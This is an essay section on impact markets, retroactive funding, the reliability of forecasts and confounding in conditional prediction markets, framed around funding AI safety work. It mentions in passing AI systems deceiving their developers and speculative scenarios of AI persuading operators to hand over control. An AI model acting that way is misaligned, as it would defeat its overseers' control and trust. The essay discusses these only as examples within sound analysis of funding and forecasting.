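### Whether investors' prices matched the verdicts

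Alexander and the prediction-market site Manifold tried the whole process in 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for successful projects related to forecasting, and investors funded 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued the results. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* (2023) reports that investors had spent $33,220 on work that the organisers valued at between $21,125 and $31,125. Only one project made a profit at the judges' median values, and two more did after the organisers raised their own offers.

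| Project | Value implied by investors' price | Organisers' final value |
|---|---|---|
| University course on rationality | $300 | $7,500 |
| Student forecasting tournament | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Calculator for sizing bets | about $5,300 | $9,200 |
| Study of long-run forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| News site built around forecasts | no investor at the founder's $20,000 | $6,000 |

The prices were a poor guide to the judges' verdicts, too high overall but far too low for the course. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidising bets on the exchange Polymarket, but the judges saw little need for the subsidy. Alexander called the disagreement "pretty damning", since the investors' whole task was to anticipate the judges. Some of the loss, however, was due to the organisers' budget. They had said they would spend between $20,000 and $40,000 however well the projects did, so investors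 as a group could break even only if the payout came near the top of that range.

The judges were also still forecasting. Alexander calculated that the course might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to give generously or do useful work, but most of the judges valued it at between $5,000 and $10,000. One judge recommended $50,000 for an unfinished project to set up an impact market for journalism in India, while the other four recommended far less. The organisers offered the project either the median, $1,000, or a later judgment that could pay up to $10,000.

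The study of long-run forecasts, whose investors lost a third of their money, is directly relevant to indicator questions. In it, David Rhys-Bernard analysed 25,000 forecasts about seven randomised experiments and found that forecasters strongly overestimated how closely short-run and long-run results are related.

Manifund, a charitable offshoot of Manifold, ran two further markets. Its community fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best of them had attracted no investors, so a simple prize would probably have worked as well. In 2024 it let investors choose among proposals that ACX had declined to fund directly. They put about $50,000 into 12 of these. About $17,000 of that came from a donor, and Manifund had handed out most of this in $500 budgets to get more people investing. Five funders agreed to judge the projects in 2025 as if each had been a grant application that was certain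 to succeed. Before those verdicts, Manifund (2024) concluded that it had not yet found a way of using certificates that improved funding decisions.

Optimism, the blockchain organisation that later tried futarchy, has spent far more on retroactive funding. Voters it chose awarded $1 million to 58 projects in 2021, 10 million of its OP tokens to 195 projects in 2023, and 30 million tokens to 501 projects in early 2024. The money went to the teams that had done the work, and there were no investors, so there were no earlier prices to compare with the voters' decisions.

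A retroactive prize changes what people do only if they expect it when they decide what to work on. *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* describes a contest that paid for articles useful to effective altruists. Only three of its 20 valid entries were new, though the organisers were fairly sure the contest had prompted those three.

### Retroactive money for AI safety

Few people have tried certificates on AI safety itself. In 2023 Manifund let entrants to Open Philanthropy's AI essay competition sell their right to any prize. In an example from *Manifund*, an archive of Alexander's posts, a writer who sees a 10% chance of winning $50,000 values an essay at $5,000, an investor who sees a 20% chance values it at $10,000, and they could settle on $7,500. Few essays came through the platform, and none won. In the 2024 market, AI Safety Tokyo was among the projects that reached their minimum funding,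 according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what certificates might have earned. Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training, raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, a notional return of 53 times what its early donors gave.

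The figure depends heavily on the share of credit. At 5% the return would be 13-fold, and at 50% it would be 133-fold. Manifund also picked the example in hindsight and thinks it may be the best AI safety grant of its year by this measure, so the example is weak evidence of how well early donors choose in general. More importantly, Coefficient Giving's grant pays for future work. The grant is some evidence of the early donors' good judgement, because a large funder came to share their optimism, but nobody has yet observed how much either group lowered the risk from AI.

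The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work on existential risk from AI, runs a similar scheme with real money. According to participants in the discussion of Manifund's post, the fund gives some people budgets for quick "speculation grants" and repays them if its main round later backs the same project. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, appears to be planning something similar. These schemes reward people for spotting early what a larger funder will like. The larger funder decides within months because it doesn't wait for the projects' results.

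Manifund concluded in its 2026 post *What happened to impact markets?* that its small trials "didn't pan out" because the sums were too small to justify the complication. It still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, and plans to demonstrate them for AI safety with notional money. One reader replied that investors have little incentive unless they are confident that someone will pay for good work. The post also suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, in which early funders can buy real shares.

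### A price cannot fall below zero

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, raise a more serious objection. The owner of a certificate profits if a project does good and loses only the purchase price if it does harm, however great the harm. Take an invented project that costs $200,000, and ignore delay:

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Certificate pays |
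|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | $10 million of good | $10 million |
| Failure | 90% | $5 million of harm | $0 |
| Average | | $3.5 million of harm | $1 million |

An investor who cares only about money would fund this project even if everyone agreed that it was harmful on average. A strategist who saw its shares trading at $1 million couldn't tell it from a project that would do nothing in the other 90% of cases.

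Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on existential risk, because well-meant projects there can spread dangerous information or speed up a race between AI companies. They also expect that projects only a market would fund are more likely to be harmful, because ordinary funders already pay for work they consider good on balance.

The usual remedy is for the final buyer to pay for the lower of a project's expected value at the start and its actual value at the end. A comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* calls this "attributed impact". The invented project was worth minus $3.5 million at the start, so its certificate would earn nothing. But buyers who know that a gamble succeeded are likely to underestimate how risky it was, and a single careless buyer is enough to keep the price up. Buyers would also have to reconstruct an old forecast, although paying later was attractive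 because it didn't require one. Alexander admits that this weakens the case for certificates, but thinks that spotting possible harms may be easier than predicting success.

The simplest form of the rule would also discourage good projects that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a harmless project costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good. Its expected value at the start is $1 million, twice its cost. Buyers would pay at most $1 million, and only if the project succeeded, so investors would receive at most $100,000 on average, a fifth of the cost.

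Readers of the objection proposed ways to make investors pay for harm. One is a deposit that the funder destroys if a project does more harm than good. Investors in the invented project expect a profit of $800,000 and would lose the deposit nine times in ten, so a deposit of about $890,000 would cancel their expected profit. A project with the same expected profit and a 1% chance of catastrophe would need a deposit of $80 million. Another is compulsory insurance. An insurer would charge at least $4.5 million to cover the invented project's expected harm, and no investor would pay that for a certificate worth $1 million. Neither proposal works for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the deposit or make a claim.

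Betting against the certificate would not help either. It is worth $1 million on average to its owner, so anyone who bet on a lower price would expect to lose money.

The remaining remedy is to screen out harmful projects. In the call for applications to ACX's 2024 market, included on the archive page *impact market*, Alexander promised to remove projects that risked severe harm and named AI safety as an especially dangerous area. The organisers of an earlier marketplace kept the power to delete certificates and preferred finished articles and papers to open-ended projects. They argued that research prizes already reward lucky gambles and don't routinely cause disasters. Supporters also pointed out that company shares limit investors' losses in the same way. One reply was that a harmful company can be sued or closed, whereas some work on existential risk has lasting effects even if it stops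 at once. Screening seems the most practical remedy for a small market, but it depends on the screeners' forecasts of harm.

### What a later judge would know

Waiting helps a judge more for some kinds of work than for others. Two years after a team publishes a method for detecting deceptive AI systems, a judge can find out whether other researchers have reproduced the result, whether the method still works on newer models and whether any company uses it. The payout to investors who backed the method would then depend on facts that nobody had when they invested.

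Even these facts can be hard for outsiders to see. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* considers whether two major AI companies or government institutes will publicly document their use of tools made by Transluce, an AI safety group. It notes that many already use the tools privately but rarely credit outside toolmakers by name. A judge who relied on public documents would undervalue the work, and investors who expected this would pay less for it.

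An averted catastrophe leaves no such evidence. Alexander asks how a funder could count the lives saved by lobbying against pandemics when success means a pandemic doesn't happen. For the funder in the opening section, a century of survival raised confidence that an intervention had worked from 50% to only 50.5%. If that funder would pay $1 million for a certain success and $500,000 for an even chance, waiting the century would raise the payment to only about $505,000.

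A final buyer could pay for the visible steps instead, such as a method that companies adopt or a law that passes. Investors' forecasts could then be checked against what happened, but the buyer would still have to decide how much each step reduces the risk. Investors would also favour work that can be judged soon. At a required return of 15%, a payment due in two years is worth about three times as much today as an equal payment due in ten.

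*What happened to impact markets?* suggests, perhaps half in jest, that the final buyer may be an aligned superintelligence, which might be able to work out what would have happened without a given piece of research. But it could pay only if humanity had survived, so investors would still lose no more on a project that ended in extinction than on one that simply failed. To discourage projects that risk extinction, the buyer would have to deduct that risk from its payments, even for projects that turned out well.

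## The case against relying on forecasts for feedback

All four proposals depend on people who can estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much an intervention would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can make such estimates well enough to guide a government. Other critics complain that forecasting has cost a great deal and changed few decisions, or that a probability alone leaves out the reasoning a strategist needs.

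### No precedent, no theory, no record

A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, by calculating from a theory they both accept, or by pointing to a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all three fail for forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class, and two sensible choices of class might give estimates 20% apart. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been the first of its kind, could also count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Most of the uncertainty is about whether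 anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and we can't learn this from any of them.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the chance of one. They extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is far less well supported than the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

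Without precedents or theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave at most a hundredth of that.

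Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores cannot show which forecasters to believe, partly for a mathematical reason. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates very small risks. Their reports differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then their log scores differ very little. The truthful forecaster's average advantage is about 0.000025 per event, while luck typically moves the score on a single event by several tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the truthful forecaster scores better, or a trillion with the Brier score.

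The number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99 out of every 100, and about 150,000 questions would be enough under the log score, or about 1,500 if every event had a chance below 1%. The actual dispute about AI would need fewer still, but there are no comparable events to score. If there were a hundred, and the true figure were 0.38%, superforecasters who said 0.38% would have a 94% chance of outscoring experts who said 3%. The lack of a reference class is therefore a more serious problem than the number of questions needed.

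Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by a group of election forecasters, but nothing similar can expose a bias about extinction. Forecasters might also be biased the other way. They have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, which people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

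Narayanan and Kapoor take that view of the burden of proof because they are concerned with governments. A government that forbids companies to release open AI models must justify the ban to the people it burdens, and they think a guess cannot justify it. A foundation choosing between two grants owes the public no such explanation, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. The objection about legitimacy therefore doesn't apply to much of AI safety strategy, but the objection about evidence still does, because a foundation has no better reference class than a government has.

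Some critics would still use forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, where a forecaster can build a relevant track record, but they advise checking how each question defines its terms. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that people who consider the risk impossible to estimate have no basis for saying this, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

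### The 2026 dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. In April 2026, Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay for effective altruists. The essay estimates that they have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argues that this much money should have produced visible results by now. Other causes have such results, including hens freed from cages, about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets, and AI laws passed. Abramovitch knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something important.

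Abramovitch says forecasting has become part of the movement's culture. It is a game that lets people be right when others are wrong, and someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge. Abramovitch argues that if forecasts were really useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they have instead paid for platforms and tools.

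The $100 million is a rough figure. Abramovitch added up entries in Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, and promised a correction after the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, denied receiving the millions the essay attributed to it. One commenter estimated that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and other long-term causes, and reached that figure only by including projects unlike ordinary forecasting. Another said the main funder's forecasting programme totalled $15.9 million in 2025. The largest grants are easier to confirm. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists two grants to FRI worth $10.08 million over three years.

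The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, before the essay appeared. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's co-founder and chief executive, replied to the essay in a long comment, disclosing this interest at the start. Abramovitch's interest is less obvious. As a successful forecaster, Abramovitch would gain status if people valued forecasting more, but Abramovitch also wants the money to go to other causes.

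Rosenberg says that FRI's work has informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models, and that FRI has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, but one case is partly public. FRI's tournament helped inspire Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks. The forecasters had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and did not think that progress on them would settle disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy told FRI that these findings played a role, and cited the tournament publicly. The forecasts did affect a grant programme, but the foundation that made the decision also funded FRI.

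The confidential cases may be more important, but outsiders cannot check them. Influence also does not always do good. When a member of the Swift Centre mentioned advising leading AI companies, one person replied that such work seemed likely to do more harm than good, but admitted to not knowing enough to be sure.

Rosenberg would judge FRI by the standards funders apply to think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. The comparison is reasonable, but it means funders have to judge forecasting without observing its effects, which is the same problem they hoped forecasts would help them with in AI safety work.

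Rosenberg also concedes that FRI has had far less impact than hoped, that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI still finds it hard to fit conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. Rosenberg is optimistic that AI will soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, but is unsure whether the research will be useful enough.

Abramovitch thinks that asking three smart people is more informative than running a market. The economist Eva Vivalt, who studies forecasts of social science experiments, pointed out that this is itself a kind of forecasting. In Vivalt's data, averaging people's forecasts reduced the squared error by about 60%, and much of that reduction came from the first five forecasters. Further adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error. These findings support small panels over large platforms, but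 only for experiments whose results researchers could later check.

### Do forecasts change decisions?

A forecast changes a decision only if it makes another option look better. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%. A forecast that rises from 10% to 30% doesn't change the decision, but one that falls from 3% to 1% reverses it. The first change is about 17 times as large as the second when measured by KL divergence, on which FRI's value of information is based. An indicator question could therefore score well and still be useless to a funder whose decision is already clear.

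Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which invited applications to build AI forecasting tools, similarly argues that if a candidate's chance of winning rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to act differently, even though the result matters to them. It suggests that conditional forecasts, such as expected emissions under a given carbon tax, will often be more useful.

A study in the magazine Asterisk (2026) examined who uses prediction market prices. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, describes one clear personal case, in which Metaculus forecasts about Covid in February 2020 prompted the author to cancel a trip that would have left them stranded. To look for wider use, the author examined about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, discarded subjects that seemed never to be useful, and used AI tools to sort the rest. That left 6,797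 markets that might help someone if they were accurate and reached the right people.

| Possible use of the price | Number of markets | Evidence of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks such as wars | 2,821 | Journalists cite the prices; energy traders and shipping companies probably benefit |
| Planning for changes in policy | 1,710 | Little, though the tariff markets look useful |
| Interpreting economic and political news | 1,647 | Little, because other forecasts already cover most of it |
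| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | Little; few decisions seem to depend on them |
| Learning something new, such as when AI will reach a milestone | A few dozen on AI | Some, but the markets are too poor to guide a decision |

Even the markets on wars mostly help people follow dangers they already know about, because traders arrive once a story is in the news. A new kind of AI failure might attract no traders until it had already done harm. Kalshi's weekly Covid markets averaged only $8,000 in trading, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. One put the chance that German cases would pass a certain level in late December 2021 at 3%. A week later the Omicron variant arrived, and cases passed that level. Asterisk also reports that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact", and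 that its conditional questions have had no users either.

The author, who argues that chatbots will serve people better than markets, now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, so the verdict is not neutral. The study also relies largely on public signs of demand, so a ministry or shipping company that quietly uses market prices would be easy to miss. Rosenberg says that much of FRI's influence is private too.

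In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander (2026) considers why accurate markets have not changed society as Alexander once predicted. In January 2026, traders who had put $6 million into the question gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Alexander found the number helpful for understanding the protests there, but the articles about them did not mention it.

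Alexander suggests several explanations. Journalists may not have caught on yet. Knowing whether a probability is 20% or 40% may help a few officials slightly and nobody else. Public debate may have improved without anyone noticing. Or the markets may cover the wrong questions, since the disagreements Alexander cares most about include whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions take a long time to resolve, depend on a policy, or are hard to settle. If the choice of questions is the main reason, a boom in betting on easier ones will do little for AI safety.

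Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, agrees that prediction markets have struggled to influence real decisions. Sempere, whose newsletter was about to lose a related grant, prefers company shares because buyers both bet on a company's success and contribute to it.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without forecasts, and most of it comes from people who sell, fund or study forecasts. In the discussion of Abramovitch's essay, Vivalt mentions plans for a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Vivalt also says that economists are only starting to use forecasts to choose how many people an experiment needs.

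### The reasoning behind the number

Suppose a panel says that a proposed law would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and parliament then removes its requirement for outside audits. The law is now nearly worthless if the panel had expected audits to do most of the good, but the change may hardly matter if it had expected the law to work by slowing companies down. A strategist can't tell from the number alone which of these the panel expected, and a government couldn't use the number to explain the law to the companies affected.

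Without the reasons, it is also hard to combine forecasts. Two advisers each start from even odds and conclude that there is a 70% chance that an AI system has deceived its developers. If they both read the same report, the combined estimate should stay near 70%. If each has separate evidence, the odds multiply:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 5.4, or a probability of 84%

Prediction markets discourage people from explaining their reasoning, because traders profit by knowing what others don't. Tournaments need many questions to distinguish skill from luck, so forecasters have little time for each one.

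Researchers can, however, ask forecasters for their reasons as well as their numbers. FRI published its tournament participants' arguments at length. Rosenberg thinks forecasts are most useful alongside a detailed report on the same subject, such as Luca Righetti's research on AI and biological weapons, but few topics have one. Coefficient Giving observes that a record of accuracy often fails to persuade decision-makers, so it sought AI tools that would explain forecasts, turn the explanations into explicit models and break vague questions into parts that people can check. Sempere's estimate for GovAI is an explicit model, with each step written out.

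But the reasons behind a forecast may be weak. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' arguments, they found hardly any quantitative models and much the same speculation as ordinary people's. Participants suggested, for example, that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Publishing such arguments is still useful, because policymakers can then see how little evidence supports the forecast.

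A stated reason may also not be the real one. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals suggests testing this in AI models by asking a model to justify an answer, changing the factor it cites, and seeing whether the answer changes. The same test could work on people. If a forecaster attributes a 5% risk mainly to a race between companies, we can ask what the risk would be if the companies agreed to slow down. A forecaster who still says 5% had some other reason. Careful questioning can recover much of a forecaster's reasoning, but it can't show that the reasoning is correct.

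### When the same people supply the risk and the remedy

Imagine that a foundation asks 20 AI safety researchers about a research programme. They all put the risk of extinction at about 20% without the programme, and think the programme would remove a tenth of that risk:

value = risk without the programme × share of the risk removed = 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The programme's estimated benefit of two percentage points depends on the size of the risk and the share of it that the programme removes. Both numbers come from one theory of how AI becomes dangerous, which the researchers learned from the same papers and from each other. If the theory is wrong, the risk may be much smaller and the programme may also be aimed at the wrong problem. If the true risk is 2% and the programme removes a hundredth of it, the benefit is 0.02 percentage points, a hundredth of the estimate.

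The researchers' agreement does little to rule this out. Agreement is evidence for a theory only if people would be less likely to agree if the theory were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the researchers would agree if the theory were true, and an 80% chance if it were false, since they would have read the same papers either way. A foundation that started with 50% confidence in the theory should then raise it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Sceptics say that forecasts merely move the uncertainty elsewhere, because the foundation has replaced its doubt about whether the programme would work with doubt about whether the researchers' theory is true.

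Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as FRI's tournament did, could make agreement even less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. But it relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they work harder, and extra work may not help when there is so little evidence. FRI has also published the tournament's medians, so participants in a future tournament could score well by staying close to them. Their estimates would then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

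Agreement between different kinds of forecasters is better evidence, but it can also mislead. In the laboratory trial with novices, every group of forecasters seems to have overestimated how much AI would help.

A foundation could instead take the two numbers from different groups. If it used the superforecasters' 0.38% for the risk and kept the researchers' estimate that the programme removes a tenth of it, the programme's value would fall to 0.038 percentage points. A single theory would no longer determine both numbers, but multiplying them might not make sense, because the researchers estimated how well the programme would deal with the danger as they understand it, and the superforecasters may have a different danger in mind.

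A foundation that funds the programme without asking for forecasts still relies on someone's beliefs about the danger and the remedy. Writing those beliefs down lets other people challenge them and exposes contradictions, which is a good reason to collect forecasts even when they don't test the programme.

People may mean different things by the risk "without the programme". A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids and climate change. We can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and future warming as if nobody had a reason to cut emissions. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two researchers may both say 20%, one imagining companies that do only what their customers demand and the other assuming that companies will adopt every safeguard now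 under discussion. They would then disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much is left for the programme to do, even though they gave the same number.

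## Does a conditional price show what a policy causes?

Even if forecasters agree on what "with" and "without" a policy mean and forecast both cases accurately, their forecasts can lead a funder to the wrong choice. This happens when something else affects both whether the policy is adopted and the outcome. Such confounding can make a good policy look dangerous, and it made the 2023 workshop's forecasts about API restrictions harder to interpret.

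A hypothetical AI law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40% in every possible world. Parliament is much more likely to pass it after a scare, such as an AI system nearly causing a disaster.

| | Chance of this world | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Chance that the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scare | 30% | 10% | 6% | 80% |
| Calm | 70% | 1% | 0.6% | 10% |

Out of 100 such worlds, the law passes in 31, of which 24 have had a scare. It fails in 69, of which only 6 have had one. Accurate forecasts are therefore

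P(U | law passes) = (24 × 6% + 7 × 0.6%) / 31 = 4.8%

P(U | law fails) = (6 × 10% + 63 × 1%) / 69 = 1.8%

The law lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, although it seems to raise it by three. The average risk would be 2.2% if parliament passed the law in all 100 worlds and 3.7% if parliament never passed it. Statisticians write the 2.2% as P(U | do(law)), the risk when someone imposes the law whatever the circumstances. The value of an intervention is the difference between two probabilities of this kind.

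Traders can't make money by correcting the error. Someone who thinks the law is good and bets on a 2.2% risk if it passes will lose on average, because the bet counts only in worlds where the law passes, and most of those worlds are frightening. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies unless their designers are careful.

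A panel can partly avoid this problem if a researcher asks its members to imagine that parliament passes the law and nothing else differs. The study of biological risk did roughly that with its safeguards. But no event can settle a forecast about an imagined change, and a market needs an actual outcome to determine whom to pay, so it can only offer bets on what happens if the law actually passes.

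*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by the blogger Anders_H, gives an example in which the choice of president doesn't affect the risk being forecast. American voters want to know whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would be more likely to provoke a North Korean nuclear attack. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, and each state determines whether the attack happens, regardless of who wins. The true risk is therefore 2/7 with either candidate. But the market would show a risk of 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, because whether North Korea's leader stays in power is related to both the election result and the attack.

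Holding separate markets for each state of the confounder might correct the problem. For the AI law, traders would bet on scare worlds and calm worlds separately, and anyone could weight the four prices by 30% and 70% to recover the correct 2.2% and 3.7%. Anders_H doubts that this is practical. Every further yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, so ten would require 2,048, and the exchange would refund nearly all the bets. Experts may also disagree about which confounders matter, or change their minds while the markets are open. A reader who had published on causal inference replied that the number of markets can stay manageable if few of the factors influence one another.

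### A bet on two coins

Anders_H thought that a market would definitely work in theory if the government committed in advance to choose by price alone, so that nothing else could influence the decision. Hanson's futarchy is close to this. In 2025 a real market on two coins showed that prices can mislead even when the decision depends on them alone.

Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reproduces the rules of a market that Bolton Bailey based on a thought experiment by dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is either a coin that always lands heads (59% chance) or one that always lands tails (41% chance). People bet on each coin, and the organiser reveals which kind B is 24 hours before trading closes. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

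Before the reveal, A was the better coin by one percentage point. Traders nevertheless bid B far above A.

They had good reason to. Suppose a trader buys a B contract for x dollars. If B is all heads, the organiser will flip it and the trader gains 1 − x. If B is all tails, there is some chance q that its price will fall and the organiser will cancel the bet, which costs the trader nothing. Otherwise the trader loses x. The trader breaks even when

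0.59 × (1 − x) = 0.41 × (1 − q) × x

which gives

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

| Chance of cancellation if B is all tails | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 4% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A cancellation chance of just over 4% is enough to price the worse coin above the better one. In Bailey's market, cancellation was nearly certain, so a B contract was worth almost a dollar before the reveal.

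Bailey's market did no damage, because everyone knew B's type by the time the organiser had to choose. In a second version of dynomight's market, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals B's type, and any other number has no effect. The closing and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so q is 50% and B trades at 74 cents. If the closing comes first, the organiser flips B without knowing its type, although A was the better choice.

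With a 59% coin, this mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If B had a 45% chance of being all heads, its break-even price would be 0.45 / (1 − 0.55 × 0.5), which is about 62 cents, and the organiser would still prefer it to the 60% coin.

Refunds thus favour poorly understood options. A market might overrate an untested AI safeguard relative to a modest one whose effects are well known, because bad news about the untested one could arrive in time to cancel the bets on it.

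### Could a legislature avoid the bias?

Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But the bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone uses that information to decide. Hanson advises market designers to avoid this sequence. He has called the problem "decision selection bias" and has discussed it since 1999. *Conditional Markets*, the slides for one of his talks, includes it in a list of potential problems.

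*Decision Selection Bias* states more generally that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack. Hanson would therefore allow people with the decision-makers' information to trade. He would also have the decision-makers announce each decision just before taking it, so that traders need not worry about later news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can hold a new market before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

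This fixes the coin market. If the organiser must choose immediately between A, B and waiting, news that B is all tails can't arrive in time to cancel bets on B. B is then worth 59 cents and A is worth 60. Waiting is worth up to 84 cents, because the organiser may learn B's type before choosing a coin. If they do, they can flip B if it is all heads and A if it is not, which gives heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% of the time.

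A policy's effect is harder to infer from conditional prices when a legislature makes the decision. Suppose parliament will vote on the invented AI law on 1 June. In January traders don't know whether there will be a scare before the vote, so the prices imply a risk of 4.8% with the law and 1.8% without it. By the morning of the vote they know, and the prices are 6% with the law and 10% without it if there was a scare, or 0.6% and 1% if there wasn't. Either pair correctly shows that the law cuts the risk by 40%.

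That only works if the scare is public. If members of parliament learn of it in a secret briefing, outside traders may still put its chance at 30% just before the vote, and the law will look as harmful as it did in January. Hanson would let officials trade after attending the briefing. Their trades would bring the price closer to the truth, but they would also profit from state secrets, and anyone watching the price could infer what the briefing contained. Parliaments also postpone votes and rewrite bills at the last moment, so a date announced in advance may not hold.

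For elections, Hanson has suggested markets whose bets count only if the result is close. A similar market could count only if the AI law passed or failed by one or two votes. Worlds where a bill narrowly passes should be much like those where it narrowly fails. Optimism's comparison of projects near its funding cut-off relies on the same reasoning. Most votes are not close, though, so traders would usually tie up their money in bets that are later cancelled.

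The timing is an even bigger problem for AI safety strategists. A foundation deciding in January whether to fund a campaign needs to know then what the law would do. If the price becomes reliable only on the morning of the vote, the foundation will already have spent the money. Hanson's remedies suit an organisation that runs the market and then immediately makes the decision itself, but most AI safety funders are trying to influence decisions made by companies and governments.

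Under futarchy proper, parliament would not vote on the law, so lawmakers' secrets could not bias the price. One critic argued in 2026 that futarchy would still fail, and called it "parasitic". The critic's example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Suppose national welfare will be 0.9 in good times and 0.4 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the statue would lower it by 0.02 in both. Suppose also that traders expect the market to approve the statue in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times. The two prices are then

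approved: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.68

rejected: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

The country builds a useless statue because approving it is a sign of good economic times. Traders profit from what they know about the economy while the country pays for the statue, so the critic compares futarchy to a parasite.

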